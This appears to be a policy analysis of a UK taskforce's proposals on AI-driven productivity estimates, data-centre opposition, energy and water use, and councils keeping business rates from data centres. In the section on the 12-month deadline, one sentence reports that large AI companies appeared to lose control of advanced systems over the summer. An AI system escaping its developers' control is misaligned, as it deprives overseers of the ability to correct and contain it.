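The September estimate of £80 billion comes from the Learning and Work Institute and the Rigby Foundation, which Rigby also chairs. It accompanies their figure of a 2.3 per cent rise in productivity, the amount an economy produces for each hour of work.

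£80 billion is 2.3 per cent of about £3.5 trillion, so the researchers had an economy of that size in mind. British GDP was roughly £3 trillion in 2025. That November, Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reported that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, expected growth of 1.4 per cent in 2026 and 1.5 per cent a year from then to 2030. If growth stays at 1.5 per cent after that, GDP in 2035 comes to £3.5 trillion before inflation.

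So the £80 billion is very probably the extra output in one year, 2035, at about today's prices. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, also reported that the modelling used the OBR's central scenario, which is consistent with this reading. £75 billion is about 2.2 per cent of the same base.

Grant described the £80 billion as a "net uplift to productivity" but did not define "net". It could mean the gain after firms have paid for AI, or the gain beyond what the economy would have achieved anyway. The costs Business Quarter listed were cyber security, data preparation, licences, integration and training, and a firm has to fund them all before it knows what it will get back.

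It is also unclear what the researchers compared their £80 billion with. The Learning and Work Institute said Britain could secure it if the government and businesses "act together to strengthen the technical skills system", which credits the whole sum to better training. Rigby credited it to "smart use of AI". Firms would gain something from AI even without a national training drive, so only the additional gain can be credited to training. Some of the £80 billion may also be counted twice, since part of it would already be in the baseline if the OBR's growth forecast includes a contribution from AI.

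### Whether the two figures share a model

The two figures could plausibly have a common origin. The same man chairs both organisations, and the figures came out within about a month of each other, have the same end date and are only £5 billion apart. Project SAIL might, for instance, have used the September model with slightly more cautious assumptions.

But at least two other estimates are just as close. techUK (2025) reported that the consultancy PwC projected AI and machine learning would add £79.3 billion to GDP by 2035. Chambers reported in *AI adoption to unlock £78.1 billion in productivity gains* that Microsoft expected about £78 billion by 2035 from AI in small and medium-sized businesses alone. Microsoft is a member of Project SAIL, so its estimate is nearly as likely to be the source as Rigby's.

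Similar totals can also come from quite different methods. In *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*, PwC started from firms' existing investment. It interviewed 504 executives at organisations with 15 or more employees, then built baseline, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios of future adoption. PwC's estimate of £79.3 billion was 2.98 per cent of GDP, which implies an economy of about £2.7 trillion. The Learning and Work Institute's estimate was slightly larger in pounds but only 2.3 per cent of an economy of £3.5 trillion. PwC's estimate of AI's proportional effect was therefore nearly a third higher.

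The £75 billion and £80 billion figures therefore can't be treated as independent estimates that confirm each other. But a flaw in the Learning and Work Institute's model is not necessarily a flaw in Project SAIL's.

### How an estimate of this kind works

Economists commonly estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying several shares together. Grant's summary of the £80 billion study gives the result but not the inputs, so the percentages below are illustrative, chosen to produce 2.3 per cent.

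1. The modeller splits jobs into tasks and estimates how much working time goes on tasks that AI could help with. Say this is 46 per cent.
2. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI suggest how much time it saves on those tasks. Say 20 per cent. If everybody used AI wherever it could help, the economy would save 9.2 per cent of its working time.
3. Not everybody will. Say that by 2035 people use AI for half of the suitable work, which brings the saving down to 4.6 per cent.
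4. Workers who lack the skills get less out of AI than the experiments suggest. Say that with good training they achieve half of the possible saving, which leaves 2.3 per cent.
5. The modeller applies this to the whole economy, and 2.3 per cent of £3.5 trillion is £80 billion.

The government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* provides British evidence for the first step. It estimates that 67 per cent of UK workers are in jobs with high exposure to AI, compared with 60 per cent in the United States. About half of these UK workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to support than replace them. Even highly exposed jobs include tasks that AI cannot do, so the share of working time exposed to AI is lower than the share of jobs.

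Because the model multiplies, halving any one input halves the answer.

| Change to the assumptions | Productivity gain | Starting from £80 billion | Starting from £75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | £80 billion | £75 billion |
| Half the adoption | 1.15% | £40 billion | £37.5 billion |
| Half the time saved | 1.15% | £40 billion | £37.5 billion |
| Half of both | about 0.6% | £20 billion | about £19 billion |

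Lowering assumed adoption from 50 to 47 per cent reduces the estimate from £80 billion to £75 billion. Nobody can forecast adoption in 2035 that precisely, so the gap between the two headline figures is too small to be meaningful.

In reality the inputs affect each other. The firms that expect to gain most from AI will generally adopt it first, so halving adoption might reduce the benefit by less than half. Training probably raises adoption as well as the time saved, because people are more likely to use tools they understand.

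The example also shows that the value of extra training depends on what workers would achieve without it. If they would achieve 30 per cent of the possible saving without the training and 50 per cent with it, AI would add £48 billion without the training, and the training would add another £32 billion. That is a good return on most plausible training budgets, but much less than the full £80 billion.

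The gain also depends on people using the time saved to produce more. If a firm uses AI to do the same work with fewer people, its productivity rises at once, but the economy produces more only when those people find other work. A 2.3 per cent rise in productivity alongside a 2.3 per cent fall in hours worked would add almost nothing to GDP.

### How British employers use AI

The most detailed official evidence on AI adoption dates from 2024. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) reports a survey of 801 employers that the research company Ipsos carried out for DSIT, almost entirely by phone, between March and June of that year. The survey excluded sole traders and the public sector. At that time, 31 per cent of employers used AI, 9 per cent planned to, and 60 per cent had no plans to.

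Of the employers using AI, 87 per cent had only partially integrated it and 1 per cent had integrated it fully, while 94 per cent said they did not rely on it. Among employers using AI or planning to, the average number of business functions involved was 1.39, so typically just one, such as IT or marketing.

By September 2026, 85 per cent of respondents to the YouGov survey used by the Learning and Work Institute said their organisations used AI to some degree. Some of the increase from 31 per cent probably comes from differences in who was asked and how. Very small firms carry a lot of weight in a sample that represents all employers, because there are so many of them. But only 26 per cent of small organisations in the newer research were not using AI at all, so much of the increase must be real.

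Only 18 per cent of respondents called their organisation's use of AI extensive, with 25 per cent at large organisations and 11 per cent at small ones (Rigby gave 13 per cent for small businesses). Business Quarter pointed out that a firm may count as an adopter because one employee occasionally drafts something with a chatbot. If only extensive use saves much time, adoption in the example above should start at about 18 per cent, which would make the gain £29 billion. Reaching £80 billion would require extensive use to nearly triple by 2035. That seems quite achievable in nine years, given how far general use spread in two years.

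The evidence on skills supports Rigby's view that training is a bottleneck. In 2024, just 11 per cent of employers had trained anyone in AI during the previous year. Employers may also overrate their staff. In the Ipsos survey, 61 per cent of employers whose staff used AI rated them good at keeping information safe and private while using it. In a separate survey of the public, Fenton and colleagues found that 19 per cent of full-time workers were confident they could do this, though the two surveys are not directly comparable.

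Money might not fix this. Half of the employers said they were unsure what training was relevant to them, 47 per cent lacked time, and 41 per cent mentioned cost. The skills tax credit that the Learning and Work Institute's researchers wanted would help with cost, but it would not necessarily help a firm work out what to teach its staff. Only 34 per cent of employers rated their senior leaders as good at finding new opportunities for AI.

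IMF staff (2026) concluded that Britain's gains from AI depend on infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and openness to trade, and found bottlenecks in all five. They considered economy-wide reforms a prerequisite and targeted help on regulation and skills a complement. Modelling a change in workforce skills alone means assuming that the other four will not hold firms back.

CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) drew on a taskforce on AI adoption and the experience of contributing businesses. This is a good way to learn what successful firms do differently, but it is less useful for estimating a national total. Businesses that offer to discuss their use of AI are probably ahead of the rest, so a national estimate should assume much lower returns than those at leading firms.

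### More work does not always mean more output

Software development is a good test of whether time saved leads to more output, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads.

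A team that writes code much faster still has to decide what to build, check the result and persuade somebody to use it. When AI speeds up one stage, the others start to limit the pace. Similarly, a law firm could draft contracts in minutes but still have to wait for a partner to review them and a client to sign.

Software releases are an imperfect measure of value, and some of the extra code may have gone into making each release better. A 30 per cent rise is also large by the standards of almost any other technology. But a forecast based on experiments that measure how fast people finish individual tasks will be too high unless it allows for delays elsewhere in the process. Firms can remove some of these delays by reorganising the work, but that takes time, which is a reason to expect the benefits to arrive late.

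### Forecasts that are much higher

Most other forecasts for Britain are higher than £75 billion, some far higher. Clifford, for example, cited £400 billion by 2030 in the Action Plan. Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, reported that Narayan had confirmed on 26 October, in a written answer to the Conservative shadow AI minister, Ben Spencer, that Google commissioned the figure in 2023 from Public First, a consultancy. Public First's *Unlocking the UK’s AI Potential*, a later report for Microsoft, put the gain from AI and cloud computing together at more than £550 billion by 2035.

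Narayan's answer also included the government's own, much lower estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. Stan gave £120 billion as the central figure. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain", but the government's central figure is still well above Project SAIL's £75 billion, and is for 2030 rather than 2035.

The forecasts are easier to compare as growth rates. The last column below shows the result of applying each rate to a £3.5 trillion economy for ten years. The government's figures in that column are its own.

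| Forecast for the UK | Extra productivity growth a year | Yearly gain at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and Work Institute and Rigby Foundation | about 0.2 percentage points | £80 billion in 2035 |
| BCG, a consultancy | 0.3 to 0.8 points | £105 billion to £290 billion in 2035 |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.2 points | £140 billion to £440 billion in 2035 |
| UK government | 0.4 to 1.3 points | £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030 |

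The OBR, which does not sell AI, is also more optimistic than Rigby's foundation. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), it thought AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, though it stressed the uncertainty and expected most of the effect in the second half of that period. That would be a big change for Britain, where Moore reported that the OBR expected underlying productivity growth of only 0.7 per cent in 2026, rising to 1 per cent by 2030. A one-off gain of 2.3 per cent equals two or three years of growth at those rates.

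The best argument that £75 billion is too low is that AI keeps improving. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* counts only what AI can already do, and calls its results conservative for that reason. It also notes that the OECD's higher scenarios for Britain allow for more capable systems in future. The trillion pounds in the title is a cumulative total over ten years, so it is closer to the other figures than it looks.

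Better AI would raise several inputs at once. In the example above, suppose that AI becomes useful for 69 per cent of working time instead of 46, saves 30 per cent of the time on each task instead of 20, and spreads to 75 per cent of suitable work instead of 50. Each input would be one and a half times as large, and the gain would more than triple, to about £270 billion a year. These assumptions are plausible. The employers Ipsos interviewed in 2024 used a chatbot more than any other product, and AI systems can now complete long pieces of work with little supervision. A system that needs less instruction might also reduce the training workers need.

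Investors are acting as though the gains will be large. Rigby wrote that AI investment was running at 3.5 per cent of world GDP, one and a half times the level at the peak of railway building. Railway investors, however, did not always get their money back. Spending on this scale also makes the technology cheaper and more widely available to firms that did not invest in it, including British ones.

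£75 billion looks cautious if it means a yearly gain in 2035. The surveys suggest that British firms are still a long way from achieving that gain, but they could reach it with today's AI, and AI will almost certainly improve. If Project SAIL meant a total over the decade, the figure is so low that it would be an odd basis for mobilising "the entire nation".

Ministers considering the Prosperity Compact need to know how much the compact itself would add, which is a smaller number. Narayan's £120 billion figure did not depend on a compact. In the example above, a compact that raised adoption in 2035 from 45 to 50 per cent would be worth £8 billion a year. That would still justify a fair amount of public money if the compact changed what ordinary firms do with AI as well as where companies build data centres.

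## The warning of public opposition within 12 months

Project SAIL urged haste because of the risk of public opposition. Its submission, which the Guardian reported on 22 October and Bot Mutiny relayed, argued that successive dry summers and rising energy bills were drawing attention to data centres. American campaigners had "stopped fully permitted datacentre projects", and even states that usually favour growth had announced temporary bans. The same arguments "have begun to appear here", the taskforce wrote, so Britain had about 12 months to win public consent through the Prosperity Compact.

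Buller (2026), in *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK*, quoted the taskforce's deadline as "a window – we think of roughly 12 months". That sounds like a judgement rather than a calculation, and Bot Mutiny's account includes no reason for choosing 12 months over six or 24. People who work to get sites approved may well judge the timing better than outsiders, but they also gain if ministers feel rushed.

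### Opposition in the United States

Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts the American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* found at least 75 in the first three months of the year, worth about $130 billion, which roughly matched the whole of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), but that was still more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period.

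These totals group six-month delays with outright cancellations. Some of the projects would probably have failed anyway, for lack of power or customers. The figures are better evidence of how often developers now meet resistance than of how much computing capacity the country has lost.

Project SAIL made the stronger claim that opponents had stopped projects which already had permission, and there is at least one good example. On 9 September a California judge ruled that Imperial County should not have approved a data centre of nearly a million square feet without a full environmental review, Bot Mutiny reported. The ruling halted the project, though a developer in that position can usually complete the review and try again.

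Moratoriums are much more common than court defeats. By August, more than 500 towns and counties were blocking or restricting data centres, according to *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026). Some places acted before any developer had applied, such as Independence County in Arkansas, which was short of water and banned new data centres until 2031 (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

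States have been slower. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, for up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, a tenth of the minimum for a British AI Growth Zone. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislators passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) described governors and state lawmakers as "iffy" about following New York. Pressure kept growing in New York, and by early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

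Texas is the better test of the claim about pro-growth states. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of data centre projects. The order did not ban construction, but a large data centre without a grid connection has to generate all its own power, so the effect could be similar. The taskforce described the American situation fairly.

The November midterm elections later strengthened the taskforce's warning. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters went against data centres on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Five Ohio towns approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Ruddock (2026),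 in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counted thirteen states rather than ten, and reported that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote.

Forty out of 41 overstates opposition to data centres among Americans in general, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and some were only advisory. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause. It is less clear that the issue won them their elections. Data Center Watch saw "limited evidence" in September that it consistently decides results, and Ruddock accepted that statewide campaigns are rarely decided by one subject.

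Ruddock also reported that a network of political groups aligned with the AI industry had spent millions on the elections to little effect. This suggests that the industry may not be able to win consent mainly by explaining itself better.

### Opposition in Britain

British opposition is smaller, but it was well established before the taskforce wrote to ministers. In February, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated two days of protests, which Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) described as part of a growing international backlash. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) pictures people in Bideford, Devon, protesting on 21 September against a proposed AI data centre on 850 acres, more than eight times the minimum area for an AI Growth Zone. GB News' *Labour must stop 'rolling out red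 carpet' for Big Tech* mentions campaigns in Essex and London, and growing opposition to a very large site near Auchtertool in Fife.

Scotland has the clearest count of local opposition. Kat Jones, director of the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland, told the Guardian that 15 communities there were campaigning against large AI data centres. That is about one campaign for every 370,000 of Scotland's 5.5 million people. Data Center Watch found 843 opposition groups in the United States, or about one for every 400,000 people. By this rough measure, opposition in Scotland is already about as organised as in the United States, though the two counts may define a group differently and an American group may be much larger.

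Campaigners have also had some results. In February, councillors in Edinburgh refused permission for a "green data centre" at South Gyle, despite a recommendation to approve it. According to Burges Salmon's *Data centres is there still a green light for new proposals*, the scheme did not meet local criteria for a genuinely green development. In Buckinghamshire, campaigners took ministers to court for approving a large data centre that the council had refused. According to The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests*, the government then admitted a "serious logical error" in approving it without sufficient environmental protections. This is the nearest British equivalent to the Californian case, because the project already had permission when the challenge began.

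One refusal and one conceded court case are not a pattern. They do show that both routes work, and campaigners elsewhere can copy them.

The polls are more favourable to the industry. *Centre of attention* reports a YouGov poll for Cavendish, a consultancy that advises developers, in which 56 per cent of people supported data centres in their area. The main reason was jobs, which 58 per cent mentioned. Cavendish pointed out that data centres create relatively few permanent jobs on site, so much of this support depends on jobs that developers can't deliver. Generation Z was the most opposed, mostly on environmental grounds. Across all ages, 43 per cent of people worried about the electricity grid and the cost to billpayers.

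People asked about data centres "in their area" also have to imagine the building for themselves. Somebody who pictures a warehouse on an industrial estate may say yes and still object to a data centre covering 850 acres of fields. I would put more weight on a poll that described a specific site, its size and its power use.

Many people have probably not made up their minds about data centres. The communications firm SEC Newgate surveyed 1,507 people online between 11 and 18 March and also studied the views of councillors on planning committees. *UK public perceptions on data centres* (2026) found that many people were not very familiar with data centres, and advised developers to explain to councillors why the country needs them and what resources they use. In April the polling company Focaldata wrote in *Data Centres Have a Black Box Problem* (2026) that nobody had "seriously tried" to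 find out what British people think about data centres.

This supports the taskforce's view that Britain still has a chance to earn consent, and it also means that opinion could move quickly in either direction. Media attention to data centres is growing. Computer Weekly reported that the Financial Times mentioned them in about 60 articles in 2022 and more than 700 in 2025, and that an industry analyst considered much of the media coverage increasingly negative.

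### Electricity use

Data centres use 1 to 2 per cent of Great Britain's electricity, according to the industry body Energy UK's *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026). That is too little to explain much of the recent rise in household bills, so public fear about their effect on present bills is greater than the evidence supports. Gas prices and the cost of the network matter far more.

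Data centres may affect bills more in future. Energy UK cites a forecast that their share of electricity use will reach 12 per cent. Great Britain uses very roughly 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, of which data centres now use somewhere between 3 and 6. A single 500-megawatt site, the smallest that qualifies as a growth zone, would use 4.4 terawatt-hours if it ran at full power all year, which could be nearly as much as all the country's data centres use today.

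Global Action Plan's *Data centres* cites a National Energy System Operator estimate that data centres could use up to 71 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2050. That may be too low if developers build what they have announced. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, reported at least 6 gigawatts of projects planned or announced in Scotland alone. At full power, those would use about 53 terawatt-hours a year, three quarters of the operator's figure for 2050. Developers often announce projects that they never build, so I expect the real number to be much lower, but residents have no good way of knowing which projects are likely to go ahead.

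In evidence published by UK Parliament, Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan complained to MPs that a new estimate of demand appeared "almost every couple of months". At the same session another witness argued that data centres help to pay for clean power. Long-term contracts to sell power to the data centre sector back about 60 per cent of the 800-megawatt Moray West wind farm, off the Scottish coast. Such contracts help developers to finance wind farms, but when there is no wind the data centres draw on whatever else is supplying the grid, often gas.

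Whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills depends on who pays for new cables and substations. A data centre that covers its full share of the network's fixed costs can reduce everyone else's share. If the network operator builds a line for a data centre that then closes or never opens, other customers may have to cover the cost.

The best-supported complaint is about local electricity shortages. Raconteur's *Data centre protests on the rise* describes how Slough, home to one of the world's largest groups of data centres, effectively ran out of power in 2021 and needed a new substation. The next year the Greater London Authority warned that a lack of electrical capacity was holding up new housing in west London, where data centres had taken much of the capacity. Data centres used only 2 per cent of the country's electricity at the time, a national figure that hides these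 local shortages.

### Water use

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. But Business Reporter's *Reconciling the UK’s AI ambitions with Net Zero reality* cites a survey of 73 data centres by techUK and the Environment Agency in which about half used waterless cooling. The common belief that every data centre uses as much water as a town is therefore wrong.

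The survey is less reassuring about the sites that companies now want to build, because it covers existing data centres, and an AI data centre of several hundred megawatts has far more heat to remove. Waterless cooling also generally uses more electricity, so a developer who responds to complaints about water use can worsen complaints about electricity use. A company's annual water use can look modest even if its demand peaks when water is scarce, because evaporative systems need the most water on hot days, when reservoirs are low and households are watering gardens.

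This makes the taskforce's point about dry summers plausible. Raconteur reported that Thames Water threatened in 2023 to restrict water supplies to data centres, so campaigners are not the only ones concerned. Hayes has asked for much more openness about water use and the chemicals in cooling systems, because he thinks the public cannot properly weigh the benefits and drawbacks without it. Companies could meet that request fairly cheaply by publishing each site's expected water use on its hottest day and its yearly total. The figures would help the industry's case if they are as good as it suggests.

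### How planning in Britain differs

The taskforce's comparison does not mention that American opponents have powers British ones lack. According to MultiState, citizens in 23 states can put their own measures on the ballot. Britain has no similar process for planning decisions.

| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Can voters ban data centres? | Yes, in many towns and counties | No |
| Can a council pause all applications? | Often | No, it has to decide each one |
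| What can a developer do after a refusal? | Usually apply again or go to court | Appeal to a government inspector |
| Can national ministers decide instead? | Rarely, as land use is a state and local matter | Yes |
| Does each large site need its own permission? | Not always, if local zoning already allows it | Nearly always |

An English council would struggle to copy Harpersville, an Alabama town that paused data centres for six months. If the council delayed a decision for too long, the developer could appeal, and if it refused without good reason, it might have to pay the developer's costs. Developers of the largest projects can bypass the council by taking the national route. Bird & Bird's *Reflections on the U.K. government’s pledge to turbocharge the data centre industry* notes that this makes a project harder to block locally. Osborne Clarke's *Data Centres* explains that ministers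 also want to be able to move a project out of the national route when another route suits the project better, for example when a data centre shares a site with a power station.

So opposition of equal strength should stop fewer projects in Britain, though it can still delay them. The last row of the table favours objectors, because nearly every large scheme requires a public decision they can oppose. They can then ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, which is how campaigners won the concession in Buckinghamshire.

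Centralised planning also carries a risk for the industry that the American system doesn't. A developer blocked in New York can try Ohio or, for now, many other states, whereas a change of national policy in England would apply everywhere. Ministers who overrule many councils also take the blame for each data centre, which could turn scattered local disputes into a national one. The Scottish and Welsh governments could become more restrictive without the UK government's agreement.

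Ireland may be a closer comparison for Britain than Ohio. Focaldata pointed out that Ireland effectively imposed a moratorium on new grid connections for data centres around Dublin. It did so mainly because the grid was short of capacity, and no public vote was needed. Parts of Britain with congested grids could face similar limits regardless of how people feel about AI.

Public opposition is not the main constraint on data centre construction in Britain at present. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reported that nearly £10 billion of data centres won approval in 2025, while companies built less than £1 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since projects are not normally finished in the year they are approved. But OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, the planned centrepiece of the North East's growth zone, partly because of energy costs, which a compact would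 not have lowered even if it had won over every resident.

### Whether 12 months is the right deadline

Jones thinks the deadline has already passed, and told the Guardian that companies had "missed the boat on containing community opposition". Her organisation coordinates the Scottish campaigns, so she has an interest in making them sound unstoppable, but she is also well placed to know how many there are. She is probably right about places like Auchtertool, because people who have spent months fighting a project rarely change sides because a national taskforce has signed something. But most of Britain has no such project nearby, and the polls suggest that opinion there is still open.

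The Guardian linked resistance to data centres with wider worry about AI safety, after some of the largest AI companies appeared to lose control of advanced systems over the summer. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause in data centre construction, said the companies were "absolutely right to be worried" about opposition in Britain. I don't know of good evidence on how many local objectors share his reasons. The concerns in Cavendish's summary were about the environment, the grid and bills. If safety became a common reason, the compact would be poorly designed to deal with it, because a new sports hall would not address the fear that the computers inside a data centre are dangerous. Another incident could also change opinion much faster than any timetable allows for.

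American experience gives some support to a period of about a year. No state had a moratorium at the start of 2026, but one did by July, and by November voters in dozens of places had approved restrictions. If Britain were now where the United States was in late 2025, 12 months would be a sensible guess. Scotland may already be at that point, while England seems further behind, and opponents there have fewer ways to win. Scotland's councils and some English ones are due to hold elections in May 2027, which could bring the issue forward where a site is disputed.

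BeBeez reported an analysis of 33 British applications in which developers waited an average of 490 days for planning consent. One took just over five years, but the average without it would still be about 450 days. A developer who applied on the day of the Guardian's report could therefore expect a decision in early 2028. If the compact took the full 12 months to set up, it would be in time for that project but too late for many applications already in the system, including those that people are protesting against now.

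Public consent also depends on what residents see happen after a compact is signed, so it would be a mistake to treat the signature as consent. *Responsible Data Centre Siting* (Peeroo and Wolf, 2026) recommends earlier public participation, independently funded scrutiny and enforceable commitments. Ministers could start on all three before a compact exists. Donald Campbell of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and fairness, accused the big companies of pushing projects through under "a blanket of secrecy". The industry could begin to answer him within weeks by publishing the expected power and water use of every site it has proposed.

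## The proposal that councils keep more tax from data centres

Under Project SAIL's proposal, councils that grant permission for a data centre would keep all the business rates from the site, at central government's expense. Developers would also contribute money or facilities to the local area in proportion to the size of the site, on terms that ministers would recommend in a national framework. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* had suggested that councils keep only "a portion" of the rates from data centres and small nuclear reactors.

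The tax revenue matters to councils because data centres bring few lasting jobs. Adam Clark's briefing for the House of Commons Library, *Data centres* (2026), gives the example of a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland. The campus could hold up to ten data centres and should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million spent.

### How business rates work in England

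1. The Valuation Office Agency gives each property a rateable value, which is roughly the rent it would fetch in a year. According to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Business rate changes from 1 April 2026*, the agency updates these values every three years. For a data centre it counts the land, the building and some fixed equipment but generally not the servers, so a site with billions of pounds' worth of chips can have a rateable value of a few million.
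2. The government sets a multiplier, the number of pence a business pays for each pound of rateable value. For 2026/27 the top rate is 50.8p, for properties with a rateable value of £500,000 or more, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Confirmation of Budget package and the Non-Domestic Rating Multipliers for 2026/2027* (2025). That includes a 2.8p surcharge to fund lower rates for shops, hotels and leisure businesses.
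3. The council multiplies the two figures, takes off any reliefs and collects the money.
4. In most of England, half of the revenue stays with local authorities and half goes to central government, which returns it to councils as grants.

London keeps about two thirds of the tax, and a few areas, including Greater Manchester and the West Midlands, already keep all of it. The taskforce's proposal would change less in those places.

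A national system redistributes some of the councils' half, because some places have far more shops and offices than others. A council that collects more than its assessed share pays the difference into the system as a "tariff", and one that collects less receives a "top-up". These payments stay roughly fixed for several years, so a council gains if a new data centre opens in the meantime, though it may have to pay a levy on the growth.

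Eventually the government resets the system, as it did in April 2026 for the first time since 2013. It recalculates what each council collects and needs, and shares past growth in tax income around the country. A council that attracts a data centre can therefore lose most of the extra income a few years later.

### A data centre with a £10 million rateable value

Suppose a company opens a new data centre with a rateable value of £10 million. At 50.8p in the pound, its bill is £5.08 million a year. (Many existing properties pay a further 1p in 2026/27, but new ones are generally exempt.) The table shows where the money goes, including when a levy takes 30 per cent of the local share. That rate is only an illustration, since the real one depends on the council's circumstances.

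| | Ordinary rules, no levy | Ordinary rules, 30% levy | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's bill | £5.08 million | £5.08 million | £5.08 million |
| Kept locally | £2.54 million | £1.78 million | £5.08 million |
| Central government's share | £2.54 million | £3.30 million | nothing |

The company pays the same in every case. Full retention costs the Treasury £2.54 million a year, or £3.3 million if it would otherwise have collected the levy.

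In an area with both a district and a county council, the district typically gets £2.03 million of the £2.54 million, the county about £460,000 and the fire authority about £50,000. The county is responsible for the roads that the construction lorries use, so ministers would need to decide whether full retention would give more money to the county as well, or only to the district that grants planning permission.

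Data Centre Solutions' *Understanding Slough's data centre cluster and its economic impact* reported that the town's 30 or more data centres pay over £30 million a year in business rates. The invented site would pay about as much as five average data centres in Slough. Planning contributions in the town have been much smaller. A scheme that approves suitable developments in advance brought local councils an average of £1.8 million a year over the ten years to 2024.

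### What already applies in growth zones

English councils with AI Growth Zones are already due to keep all of this tax for 25 years, under a promise made in November 2025. The UK government estimated the benefit at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. The housing and local government ministry must first make regulations, and the change should take effect in April 2027. It will not apply where a council already has a similar arrangement for a zone.

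The 25-year term may matter more than the 100 per cent share. The hypothetical data centre would pay £127 million over that period at today's rates, and the council would keep all of it. Under the ordinary rules, if a reset came after five years, the area would have kept at most £12.7 million by then, and would afterwards receive only its allocation under the national formula. However, the zones' 25 years probably start in April 2027, so the council would keep 21 years of revenue from a data centre that opened in 2031.

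When the Guardian asked about the taskforce's proposal, a government spokesperson pointed to this policy, as Bot Mutiny reported. That is only a partial answer, because two of the five growth zones are in England and most English data centres are outside them. The taskforce was in effect asking ministers to extend the growth zone rule to any council that accepts a data centre.

Ministers in London can't do this for the rest of the UK, where business rates are devolved.

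| | Who sets the tax rate | What the host council gains from a new data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | The Scottish government | Usually little, because ministers guarantee each council a combined total of rates and grant |
| Wales | The Welsh government | Very little, because ministers pool the revenue and distribute it by adult population |
| Northern Ireland | The Executive sets a regional rate and each council sets a district rate | The district rate paid on the site |

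A council in Lanarkshire or North Wales could therefore host a very large data centre and gain almost nothing directly from the tax the centre pays. Scottish and Welsh ministers have let councils keep growth in business rates in freeports. They could make a similar exception for data centres, but would have to weigh it against the cost to their other councils. In Northern Ireland, councils already keep the rate they set themselves, which achieves part of what the taskforce wants.

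### Who would lose the money

Donald Campbell of Foxglove told the Guardian that under the taskforce's plan "these wealthy tech giants would not pay a penny more". He said the extra money for councils would come "from the pocket of central government services like the NHS".

The example shows that he is right about the companies' tax bills. But central government returns its share of business rates to councils, so other councils would probably lose money before the NHS did, particularly poorer ones without the land or power to attract a data centre. If the Treasury made up their losses from general taxation, it would have less for everything else, including the NHS.

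One reply is that if full retention persuades a council to approve a data centre it would otherwise have refused, the Treasury gives up no tax it would have received, and may gain from other taxes. But the Treasury would lose £2.54 million a year on every similar site that would have been built anyway. It could not recover that loss through business rates, however many data centres the policy produced, because councils would keep all the business rates from the new sites too.

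The Tony Blair Institute's version avoids this problem. If councils kept 75 per cent, the host area would get £3.81 million from the hypothetical data centre and the Treasury would still get £1.27 million. The Treasury would break even on business rates if the policy doubled the number of data centres, which is a lot to expect but possible.

The incentive may also be weaker than it looks, because under planning guidance in England councils should not base approval on the money a development could raise for them. Councillors can still consider revenue when they decide whether to seek out developers or set aside land, but they need planning reasons to approve an application. Residents who already suspect that the council wants the money may trust its decision less if it keeps twice as much of the tax.

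Project SAIL had reportedly not calculated what the proposal would cost central government, which is a weakness in a request to the Treasury. A rough estimate is possible, though. According to the House of Commons Library, the government thinks the country will need about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, three times what it has now.

- Slough's data centres have a total capacity of 1 gigawatt and pay about £30 million a year. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would bring in £180 million, and the Treasury would give up half, or £90 million.
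- Six gigawatts is also equal to twelve growth zone sites of 500 megawatts. At £5 million to £10 million each, they would bring in £60 million to £120 million, and the Treasury would give up £30 million to £60 million.

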